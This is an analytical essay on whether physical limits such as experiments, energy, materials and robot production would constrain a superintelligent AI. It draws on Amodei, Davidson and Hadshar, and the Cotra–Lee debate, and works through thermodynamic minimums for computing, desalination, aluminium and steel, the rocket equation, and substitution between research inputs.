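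In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, an undated post on The Technium, Kelly predicted that people would be able to buy as much artificial intelligence as they could afford, and that humans would supply other things, including perseverance. The first prediction looks right so far, but the second looks weaker because Kapoor and Narayanan see mounting evidence that AI agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

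Other claims do not depend on how good AI is. Kelly was already assuming a smarter-than-human AI when he wrote that the speed of cells would limit the speed of research on them. Another of the five assumptions he listed was that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems, and the objection that solutions also need data and equipment is still as strong. Chollet's point about shifting bottlenecks applies to any system with several necessary parts.

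Narayanan and Kapoor also intend their view to hold however fast AI improves. In a September 2025 guide to the view in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that an AI system cannot remove limits outside itself by improving its own design. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. A system could also reduce the outside limits directly by building more equipment. Yudkowsky asked Chollet why an agent that could design its own molecular machinery would not start building von Neumann machines, which make copies of themselves. Such an agent would still have to wait for each experiment, but it would no longer have to share the city's ten laboratories.

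## The view that limits loosen as machines build machines

An agent that can build equipment does not have to keep sharing ten laboratories. It can put some of its early resources into instruments, robots and factories, then use these to gather the material and energy to build more of them. Several writers therefore expect physical limits to slow a capable AI system at first and then to loosen.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

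Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out a version of this view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can order materials, direct people, and control existing robots and laboratory equipment. He rejects both the prediction that such a system would transform the world within days and the prediction that it would add very little.

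Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics to find the middle ground. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains almost nothing by hiring another pilot. Amodei wants people to ask, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task and over what period. He lists five factors that can limit what intelligence can achieve.

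- The outside world has its own speed, as Kelly argued about cells.
- Data may be missing. Like Kelly, Amodei gives particle physics as an example.
- Some systems are chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements 1,000 times more precise extend a forecast by only ten days.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

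Amodei expects these limits, except for the laws of physics, to weaken over time but not vanish. An AI system might learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator, or help redesign clinical trials.

Amodei's most detailed case is biology, where he guesses that AI could make major discoveries at least ten times more frequent and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain is possible only if waiting that nobody can shorten, skip or run in parallel takes up at most a tenth of the time now. Amodei thinks many discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at once, and that scientists have missed some for years. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool about 25 years after they first came across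 it. But lack of insight does not explain the whole delay, because biologists needed experiments to find out what CRISPR did, and confirmed only in 2007 that it protects bacteria from viruses. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time.

In clinical trials, better thinking can reduce the need for experiments without making them run faster. Amodei says that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a benefit. The number required falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Larger effects help less with ageing, because it takes decades. He thinks researchers studying ageing most need a reliable early measure of whether a treatment is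 working.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei does expect AI to build more powerful AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because other factors will increasingly limit what the extra intelligence can do. His argument depends on how quickly those limits loosen, which he leaves open outside the fields he discusses.

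### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to start later and run more slowly than the rapid self-improvement of AI software, because physical tasks are more varied than AI research tasks, data about them cost more to collect, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

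They divide the process into three stages, starting with *AI-directed human labour*. Workers wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch what they do, advise them as they work, and reorganise whole factories. This requires no new robots, so Davidson and Hadshar think it will probably come first. They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, and the summary of the online version of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that this could happen within a few years. The estimate combines three factors:

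| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 | Office workers move to manual jobs once AI does their old ones |

Multiplied together, these come to 12, which they round to 10. They say they are uncertain about the size of each. The first two may overlap, because a top firm may owe some of its lead to good workers. The third looks the most doubtful. To double the manual workforce, employers would need as many willing newcomers as they have manual workers now, and the newcomers would need tools. None of the factors covers materials. A workshop that makes ten times as many brackets needs nearly ten times as much iron, unless it was wasting a lot before.

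People can work only so efficiently, so this gain comes once. Further growth needs *fully autonomous robot factories*. Davidson and Hadshar picture a network of factories that can reproduce itself as a whole, rather than single robots that copy themselves. The factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and the number of workers would grow along with the number of factories. They think this is technologically feasible because human bodies already do every manual job, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible design. They also expect strong economic and military incentives to build such factories, though they note that people may choose not to. They tentatively suggest that the number of robots could at first double in about a year, although they settle on "a few years" in an appendix.

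Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, expects this stage to go faster. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary of her interview with him, superintelligent AI is limited by its lack of physical reach, so it invests heavily in robotics and creates a robot economy within months by converting car factories. Conversion would save the time needed to put up new buildings, but once all the car factories had been converted, further growth would require building new factories.

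Davidson and Hadshar guess that raw materials will not stop this growth. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth because people used materials more efficiently, switched to others or got better at mining. The human body also shows that a capable machine can consist mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, which would leave energy as the main limit. The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because an economy growing 3 per cent a year had decades to adjust, whereas an industry that doubled every year would need about 1,000 times as much material after ten years, unless it learned to use less. Limits could also tighten before they loosen. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks computing might become more than ten times as expensive before robots take over its supply chain and bring the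 price down.

The last stage is *nanotechnology*, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things can take in material faster for their size. A cube 1 centimetre wide has 6 square centimetres of surface for each cubic centimetre of volume, while a cube 1 millimetre wide has 60. If both take in material at the same rate per unit of surface, the small cube takes in its own weight in a tenth of the time. Bacteria do reproduce faster than large animals, and Davidson and Hadshar argue that tiny machines could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. But the machines would also have to build everything else in a modern economy, perhaps on instructions from AI systems, and bacteria may be too simple to do this. Biology gives good evidence that fast replication is possible, but much weaker evidence that anyone could direct it to make complex products such as jet engines.

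### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* means AI systems with enough machines and infrastructure to maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed it as a forecasting milestone in January 2026. Her test is whether the AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations and the buildings that house their chips. More efficient software would let them run more copies for a while, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch new chips. Being able to build the necessary robots would not be enough, because if people still ran the power stations when they died, the AI systems might not build enough robots in time to keep the electricity on.

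In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk magazine later that year, Cotra debated the milestone with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

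Lee bases his caution on robots he has reported on. Six years ago he saw Starship's small delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major hardware breakthrough. He also recalls that Waymo's self-driving cars could handle 99 per cent of cases ten years ago. Getting to 99.99 per cent meant cutting failures a hundredfold, and nobody could predict how long that would take. The roboticist Rodney Brooks likewise writes that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

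Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful, but they disagree about why. Lee thinks the bodies are not good enough. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick up a delicate object without crushing it, because human hands have a far better sense of touch and move more precisely. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that extra sensors might help robot hands, as radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, help self-driving cars make up for cameras worse than human eyes. Cotra accepts that hands may be a problem, and would like to know whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. She leans towards thinking that robots mainly lack good control, in which case better AI could make existing bodies much more useful.

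Remote control offers a partial test of whether control software limits a robot. If a skilled operator still cannot do a job through the robot, it needs a better body, better sensors or a better connection. If she can, better software might be enough, and it may come soon. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives 2030 as his median date for robots that can run a household on their own. He has a stake in that forecast. Even if he is right, robots that can do housework may still wear out quickly.

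Lee's other objection to robot bodies is that they need too much repair. With food and rest, a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge, and need repairs after a few days. Lee agrees with Cotra that production costs fall predictably once manufacturing takes off, but he doesn't think durability improves in the same way. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

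Much therefore depends on how many robots an AI population needs. Cotra thinks millions would be enough. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years, which is enough for Cotra's figure but far too few for Lee's. If each robot lasts only a week, the number working at any one time will fall short of even Cotra's figure.

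They also disagree about how many people would have to stay. Cotra suggested that a few thousand might be enough, wearing cameras and earpieces so that AI could direct them. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the remaining jobs are scattered across places like a mine in Chile, telephone poles and crawl spaces. Suppose robots do 99 per cent of the work at 100,000 remote sites, but each site needs a person on hand day and night for the rest. With three shifts, that takes 300,000 people, even if each of them works for only five minutes a shift.

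Lee expects companies to accept this arrangement, because a cheap specialised machine with a human helper will usually beat a humanoid robot. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the scattered jobs together, much as language models learned to write essays, code and answer history questions from the same broad training. She also sees strong pressure to automate chip factories, since demand for AI chips already exceeds supply. Lee is not sure that labour is what limits those factories' output, and suspects that the workers know things nobody has written down.

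In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce something, however little, without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. She notes that farming has not reached even adequacy, because harvests would fall to nothing without people, although losing the machines would probably cut them by well over 90 per cent. She expects AI research to pass all three levels first and to produce systems that learn physical skills from far less data. She thinks automating the production of AI would then mainly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places. Lee's examples suggest that this step could take decades.

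Cotra's forecast relies partly on robots, but she also thinks superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee grants that a smart enough AI would probably find a solution, but he compares the problem to building a bird. Engineers can make aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but they are nowhere near making one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. A machine with the strengths of a human body might similarly need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

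Cotra and Lee each named evidence that would change their mind. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer. She also wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it needs, a number she guesses is in the tens of millions today. Lee would shorten his forecast if the number of humanoid robots rose rapidly and they became cheap and reliable. He would do so even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign other machines to have bigger knobs.

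### The questions that divide the three views

People who stress knowledge, people who stress the physical world and people who expect its limits to loosen disagree mainly about five factual questions.

1. How far is present practice from the physical minimum? Yudkowsky and Soares think it is very far.
2. How much can thinking replace experiments, equipment and other scarce inputs? Kelly expects it to replace little in biology, while Amodei thinks it can replace more as methods improve.
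3. Can a small set of tools make all the others? If not, even a highly automated industry will keep needing parts or people from outside.
4. Do AI systems actually find, build and use helpful tools? An agent that could build a useful machine gains nothing if it never thinks of doing so.
5. How fast can machinery multiply? If factories can double in a year, a shortage of machines may soon pass. If doubling takes decades, most agents will have to work with roughly the machines that already exist.

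## How far present practice is from the physical minimum

Some technology falls far short of what physics permits, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. Today's chips use millions of times the minimum energy for each calculation. But the best aluminium smelters use only about twice their minimum, so no discovery could cut their energy use by more than about half. How much energy an agent can save through better knowledge therefore depends heavily on the task.

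### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Computers use energy partly because they discard information. An AND gate, a basic part of a chip, takes in two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) points out that when the gate outputs 0, the exact inputs are lost, because three different pairs give that result. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy.

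A memory that consists of one gas molecule in a box shows where this cost comes from. A partition divides the box in two, and the molecule's position stands for 0 on the left and 1 on the right. To erase the bit, someone removes the partition and slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half. The memory now holds 0, whatever it held before. At temperature *T* and volume *V*, the molecule pushes back with an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Adding up the work as the volume halves gives

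*W* = *kT* ln 2.

This energy leaves the box as heat. No device could do better, because erasing a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1 lowers the memory's entropy by *k* ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the bound is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A colder chip would have a lower bound, but even an ideal refrigerator would use as much energy as the chip saved.

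### The gap in computing

In March 2025, Forethought used Landauer's bound to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. The estimate counts floating-point operations, the single additions or multiplications that AI models perform in huge numbers.

1. One joule pays for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.
2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases about 8 bits. Intermediate steps erase a few more, and Forethought rounds the total to 10.
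3. One joule therefore pays for at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.
4. Chips at the time managed about 10¹³ per joule, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Forethought calls the source of this estimate a rough research note, as it does *The Industrial Explosion*. The figure of 10 erasures assumes an almost perfectly efficient circuit. If the true number were 100, the gap would still be about 300,000-fold. Chips have also improved since March 2025, but by far less than that.

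Landauer's bound does not apply to reversible computing, in which every step preserves enough information to undo it. A reversible gate might output one of its inputs along with the result, so that no information is lost. The computer can then copy the final answer and run the calculation backwards to clear its memory. The figure of 3 × 10¹⁹ is therefore not an absolute ceiling. However, reversible computing takes extra time and memory, and nobody has built a reversible machine that competes with ordinary chips.

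Present chip designs will run out of improvements much sooner. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the limit for CMOS, the technology in nearly all of today's processors. It assumes that a transistor needs roughly 10 to 300 times Landauer's minimum per switch, mainly to keep random heat from flipping its state. It also assumes that a 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and that each switch charges a tiny wire. In the middle of the paper's ranges, switching the transistors and charging the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

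After sampling many combinations of these assumptions, their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times better than Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the possible improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Forethought uses the 200-fold estimate for the present kind of chip, so the remaining factor of about 15,000 would require a different kind. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years and the full 3-million-fold gain about 58.

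Closing a large energy gap can save little money. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. A new chip with the same price and speed that used 200 times less energy would reduce the total cost by only about 9 per cent. Energy would matter more if chips became much cheaper. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity buys about 5 × 10¹⁹ of the H100's 16-bit operations, and at the estimated CMOS limit it would buy about 10²².

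Forethought also looked at software and at the number of chips. For software, it put the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations and guessed, well before GPT-6 existed, that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful in both, AI training could become 100,000 times more efficient, or five orders of magnitude, before it matched people. Brains are unlikely to be the best possible learners, so Forethought added another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to these five and took the middle of the range, about 12 in total. This estimate is much weaker than the one for chips because it rests on a comparison with brains, not on a physical law.

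Forethought based its estimate of the number of chips on how much energy people could supply. AI could take 100 times its present share of electricity, and solar power on Earth could raise the total supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases could provide about 300,000 times more energy for chips. This gain would come from expanding the energy budget, which would require an enormous number of solar panels, and using the energy would require an enormous number of chip factories.

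### Why materials have a minimum energy

Industrial processes also have physical minimums, which chemists calculate with the Gibbs free energy, *G* = *H* − *TS*. Here *H* is the enthalpy (roughly, the heat content), *T* the temperature and *S* the entropy. At constant temperature and pressure, a change that raises *G* by some amount needs at least that much work. Separating salt from water takes work because they have more entropy mixed than apart. Separating aluminium from oxygen takes much more work because they bind strongly. Since *G* depends only on the state of the materials, a new process with the same starting material and product has the same minimum.

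Desalination shows how the calculation works. Fresh water flows into seawater through a membrane that blocks salt, unless something pushes back with a pressure of about 27 atmospheres, called the osmotic pressure. To force fresh water out, a plant has to push at least that hard, which takes 0.76 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for each cubic metre at the start. The remaining water then becomes saltier. When a plant has extracted a fraction *r* of the water, the osmotic pressure has risen by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*), and the average minimum per cubic metre of fresh water is

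(0.76/*r*) × ln(1/(1 − *r*)) kWh.

For a plant that extracts half the water, this comes to about 1.05 kWh. The result contains ln 2 for the same reason Landauer's bound does, because the salt ends up in half the original volume of water, just as the molecule ends up in half its box.

American seawater desalination plants used 478 gigawatt-hours to make 128 million cubic metres of drinking water in 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's 2017 desalination study, *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Savings Opportunities*. That is about 3.7 kWh per cubic metre, or 3.5 times the physical minimum. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads world with 16m cubic meters of desalinated water daily* reports 2.34 kWh per cubic metre for the whole process at the Shuaiba 5 plant, a little over twice the minimum.

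Some lower records are harder to compare. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia sets new world record for lowest desalination energy use* reports 1.55 kWh at a plant in Yanbu in 2026, down from a previous record of 1.7 kWh. Guinness World Records' *Lowest energy consumption for a reverse osmosis water separation step* lists 1.7 kWh as the energy for separating the salt, so the new figure may also leave out the energy for bringing in and cleaning the water.

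Better design could close much of the remaining gap. An ordinary plant pumps all its water at the pressure needed for the saltiest water at the end, so extracting half of it as fresh water takes at least 1.5 kWh, even with perfect pumps. A batch plant treats a fixed quantity at a time, so it can raise the pressure gradually as the water gets saltier. In Purdue University's *Batch design cuts excess energy consumption in reverse osmosis desalination by 82%*, a study of 39 plants, researchers calculated that the best existing methods could remove 69 per cent of the energy used above the minimum, and that future methods such as batch plants could remove 82 per cent. These savings would lower the American average to about 1.9 and 1.5 kWh respectively.

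### Aluminium and steel

Smelters make aluminium by passing electricity through dissolved aluminium oxide, using carbon electrodes that take up the oxygen. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities* (2017) for aluminium gives figures equivalent to a minimum of 6.0 kWh per kilogram for this step. Typical American smelters used 15.1 kWh in 2010, and best practice worldwide was 11.7. Technologies then in development might reach 7.9. *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* gives a slightly higher minimum, 6.34 kWh, and a heat loss of about half the energy put into smelting.

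In steelmaking, the gap between actual and minimum energy use varies by step. *Theoretical Minimum Energies To Produce Steel for Selected Conditions* (Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues, 2000) compares the minimums with average practice in the United States, Japan and Europe. Making a tonne of liquid steel from blast-furnace iron and some scrap took 10.5 to 11.5 gigajoules (GJ), against a minimum of 7.9. Hot rolling, which presses the steel into sheets, took 2.0 to 2.4 GJ, against a minimum of 0.03. Changing a metal's shape needs very little energy in principle, but mills let the steel cool after casting and then reheat it.

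| Process | Minimum | Practice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-bit operation on a chip | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹³ J (2025) | about 3 million |
| One cubic metre of fresh water from seawater | 1.05 kWh | 2.34 kWh (Shuaiba 5) | 2.2 |
| Smelting one kilogram of aluminium | 6.0 kWh | 11.7 kWh (best) | 2.0 |
| One tonne of liquid steel, mostly from ore | 7.9 GJ | 10.5–11.5 GJ (average, 2000) | 1.3–1.5 |
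| One tonne of liquid steel from scrap | 1.3 GJ | 2.1–2.4 GJ (average, 2000) | 1.6–1.8 |
| Hot rolling one tonne of steel | 0.03 GJ | 2.0–2.4 GJ (average, 2000) | about 70 |

A step with a small ratio can still offer large savings if it uses a lot of energy. Hot and cold rolling together use about 3.4 GJ per tonne, nearly all of it avoidable in principle. Fruehan and colleagues calculated that rolling the steel while it is still hot from casting would cut the rolling energy by about 80 per cent. Making the liquid steel has a much smaller ratio than rolling but uses far more energy, so reaching its minimum would save about the same amount, 3.1 GJ per tonne. Even if every step reached its minimum, the total would fall only from about 14 GJ per tonne to 8.

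The steel figures are old, and practice has probably moved closer to the minimum since. The minimum also depends on which steps it includes. *Theoretical Energy Consumption Analysis for Sustainable Practices in Iron and Steel Industry* puts the minimum for ironmaking at 8.38 GJ and adds 2.51 GJ for making coke, the baked coal that goes into a blast furnace. Fruehan and colleagues leave coke out because steelmaking does not need it in theory. A method that works without coke could therefore save energy that no improvement to coke ovens could save.

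### Avoiding the process

An agent can sometimes use less energy than the physical minimum for one process by choosing a different process. Aluminium scrap is already metal, so recycling it doesn't require removing the oxygen again. In the U.S. Department of Energy's best-practice figures, preparing and melting scrap takes about 0.9 kWh per kilogram, while making new aluminium from ore takes about 15.8 kWh across all steps. Recycling therefore uses less than a sixth of the 6.0 kWh per kilogram that a perfect smelter would need.

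The supply of scrap limits recycling, and the limit is tighter the faster production grows. If production doubles every ten years and products last 20 years, today's scrap comes from a time when production was a quarter of what it is now, so it can supply at most a quarter of the metal. If production doubled every year and machines lasted five years, scrap could supply at most about 3 per cent.

Fresh water can also come from a river. The U.S. Department of Energy gives an American average of 0.29 kWh per cubic metre for extracting, moving and treating fresh water. This is well below the minimum for desalination because the sun has already separated the water from the salt by evaporating it from the sea. In Southern California, where much of the water travels a long way, the average is 2.6 kWh, more than the whole desalination process uses at Shuaiba 5.

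Another option is to change the material. Aluminium conducts electricity about 61 per cent as well as copper, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current with the same losses. But aluminium is so light that the thicker cable weighs only half as much. Power companies can use it for overhead lines, where there is plenty of room, but the thicker wire may not fit in a compact motor.

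The physical minimum for a task depends on how exactly the task is specified. If the required end state is "an iron bracket of this shape", the agent has to supply the iron. If it is "a shelf that holds 20 kilograms", the agent can use wood, make a thinner bracket with the same strength, or stand the shelf on the floor. People often specify a method or material when they only care about the result. In those cases, an agent that knows more about design could achieve the result with fewer resources without making any industrial process more efficient.

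### Limits on material

If a task requires a certain element, greater efficiency can reduce how much is wasted but not how much the product contains. Chemical reactions rearrange atoms but cannot change one element into another. Pure iron oxide is about 70 per cent iron by weight, so making a tonne of iron from it takes at least 1.43 tonnes, however efficient the furnace is. Nuclear reactions can change elements, as in Deutsch's example of making gold from hydrogen, but they involve roughly a million times more energy per atom than chemical reactions do, so for bulk materials it is nearly always easier to find an element than to make it.

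The *grade* of an ore is the share of it that consists of the wanted metal, so a thousand tonnes of ore with a grade of 0.5 per cent contain 5 tonnes of metal. If a mine already recovers 85 per cent of the metal in its ore, perfect recovery would yield only about 18 per cent more metal. Poor ore also contains more waste rock to heat and remove. Fruehan and colleagues found that impurities in iron ore and coal raise the minimum energy for ironmaking by about 6 per cent, and worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry* lists ore type and quality among the factors that determine how efficient a steelworks can be.

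The extra energy needed to extract scarce metals from low-grade ore depends mostly on the method. Suppose that digging and crushing rock takes 20 kWh per tonne. A kilogram of copper then takes 2 kWh at a grade of 1 per cent and 20 kWh at 0.1 per cent, because the mine must handle ten times as much rock. The minimum energy for separating an ideal mixture grows only with the logarithm of the dilution, from about 0.05 to 0.07 kWh per kilogram. In principle, a method that dissolved the copper without crushing all the rock could save most of the energy, though the amount of copper in the deposit would still limit the yield.

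### The rocket equation

In some tasks, the amount of material rises exponentially with what the agent wants to achieve. A rocket moves forward by throwing propellant backwards. If a rocket of mass *m* expels a little mass at speed *u* relative to itself, conservation of momentum gives *m* d*v* = −*u* d*m*. Adding up these small changes over the whole flight gives the rocket equation,

*m*₀ = *m*₁ × e^(Δ*v*/*u*),

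where *m*₀ is the mass at the start, *m*₁ the mass after the engine stops, and Δ*v* the change of speed. The mass grows exponentially because the propellant for the end of the flight is part of the load at the beginning.

Suppose a spacecraft with a mass of 10 tonnes without propellant has to reach low Earth orbit. This takes a change of speed of roughly 9 kilometres per second, including losses on the way up. The best engines that burn hydrogen with oxygen have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. If an engine turned all the energy of the reaction into motion of the exhaust, that speed would be about 5.2 kilometres per second.

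| Change of speed (km/s) | Starting mass, exhaust at 4.5 km/s | Starting mass, exhaust at 5.2 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 74 tonnes | 56 tonnes |
| 18 | 546 tonnes | 319 tonnes |
| 27 | 4,034 tonnes | 1,799 tonnes |

A perfect engine of this kind would cut the starting mass by less than half for a velocity change of 18 kilometres per second. Real masses would be higher because the example leaves out the larger tanks needed to hold more propellant.

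An agent could use much less propellant with an ion engine, which uses electricity to expel charged atoms at speeds that can reach 30 kilometres per second. At that exhaust speed, the spacecraft would need only 8.2 tonnes of propellant for a change of 18 kilometres per second, instead of 536. But it would also need a power source that supplies at least 3.7 × 10¹² joules to accelerate this propellant, and an engine with 100 kilowatts of power in its exhaust would have to run for more than a year. Its thrust would also be far too weak to lift the spacecraft off the ground.

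Infrastructure can also reduce the propellant the spacecraft needs. If it could refuel halfway with propellant made from local ice, it would need two loads of 64 tonnes instead of one of 536, though someone would first have to build a plant to make the propellant.

### What the gaps mean for the three views

Computing best supports the knowledge view, because better designs could save far more energy there than in any of the industrial processes above. Hot rolling shows that large gaps also exist in old industries. Deutsch's claim that the right knowledge can achieve whatever physics permits does not help find such gaps, because it is equally true of a process that uses twice its minimum energy and one that uses 3 million times its minimum. An agent would have to look at each task separately, and it would often gain most by questioning how people had specified it.

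The figures for water, aluminium and liquid steel support the view that the physical world sets the limit. Even if thinking took a millionth of the energy it does now, smelting a kilogram of new aluminium would still take at least 6 kWh. Metal and electricity could therefore become the main costs for an agent with very cheap computation, the kind of shifting bottleneck Chollet described.

The argument that machines will loosen the limits does not require large gains in efficiency, but it does require a much larger supply of energy and materials. If output of new aluminium rose tenfold, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, smelters running at the physical minimum would still use about five times as much electricity as today's output would need at best practice. Most of the growth would have to come from building more power stations, mines and smelters.

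## How far thinking can replace experiments and scarce inputs

An agent cannot push a smelter below its physical minimum, but it may still get more from the same metal, equipment or laboratory time by thinking harder about how to use them. A chemist who plans well might learn as much from 20 experiments as a careless one learns from 100. Kelly and Amodei disagree about how far this can go. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another in production.

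### A formula with a ceiling

Suppose a research project has two inputs: thinking, *R*, and a fixed input, *C*, such as laboratory time. Economists often describe its output *Y* with the constant-elasticity production function,

*Y* = [α*R*^ρ + (1 − α)*C*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight on thinking is α, which is between 0 and 1, and ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If thinking becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to *C*, a firm that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more *C* for each unit of thinking. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like nuts and bolts.

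If α is 0.5 and *C* and *R* are both 1, output is also 1. With *C* fixed and ρ negative, *R*^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking (*R*) grows, and output approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). When the elasticity σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so unlimited thinking can at most double output. At σ = 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the ceiling is 2⁴, or 16. At σ = 1, the formula becomes *Y* = √*R*, which grows slowly but without limit. When σ is above 1, output grows faster, and the project could even produce output without *C*.

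| σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, the formula gives an output of 1/(α/*R* + 1 − α), which is Amdahl's law for the speed-up of a project that spends a share 1 − α of its time waiting. In these terms, Kelly's objection to thinkism is that biology has a low elasticity and a lot of waiting.

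At σ = 0.5, raising the weight on thinking from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the ceiling from 2 to 10. A project also has more to gain from thinking if it starts with little of it. With a weight of 0.5 and *R* = 0.1 at the start, output is only 0.18, and unlimited thinking raises it 11-fold. The ceiling is proportional to *C*, so a robotic laboratory that runs four times as many experiments raises it fourfold, even if thinking replaces experiments no better than before.

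### Estimates for AI research

AI research has two main inputs, researchers and the computation they use for experiments. Economists want to know the elasticity of substitution between them (σ), which measures how easily one can replace the other, because AI systems may soon supply most of the research labour while the number of chips grows slowly. If σ is well below 1, the shortage of chips would soon limit how much the extra labour could speed up research.

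Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. If *K* is research computation, *H* the number of staff, *w* the wage and *r* the price of computation, a firm that minimises its costs will follow

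ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant.

The slope of the line through the data gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would mean that labour and computation can easily replace each other.

Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the biggest ones in use, so Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate using the number of these frontier-size experiments a firm could run, instead of its total research computation. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

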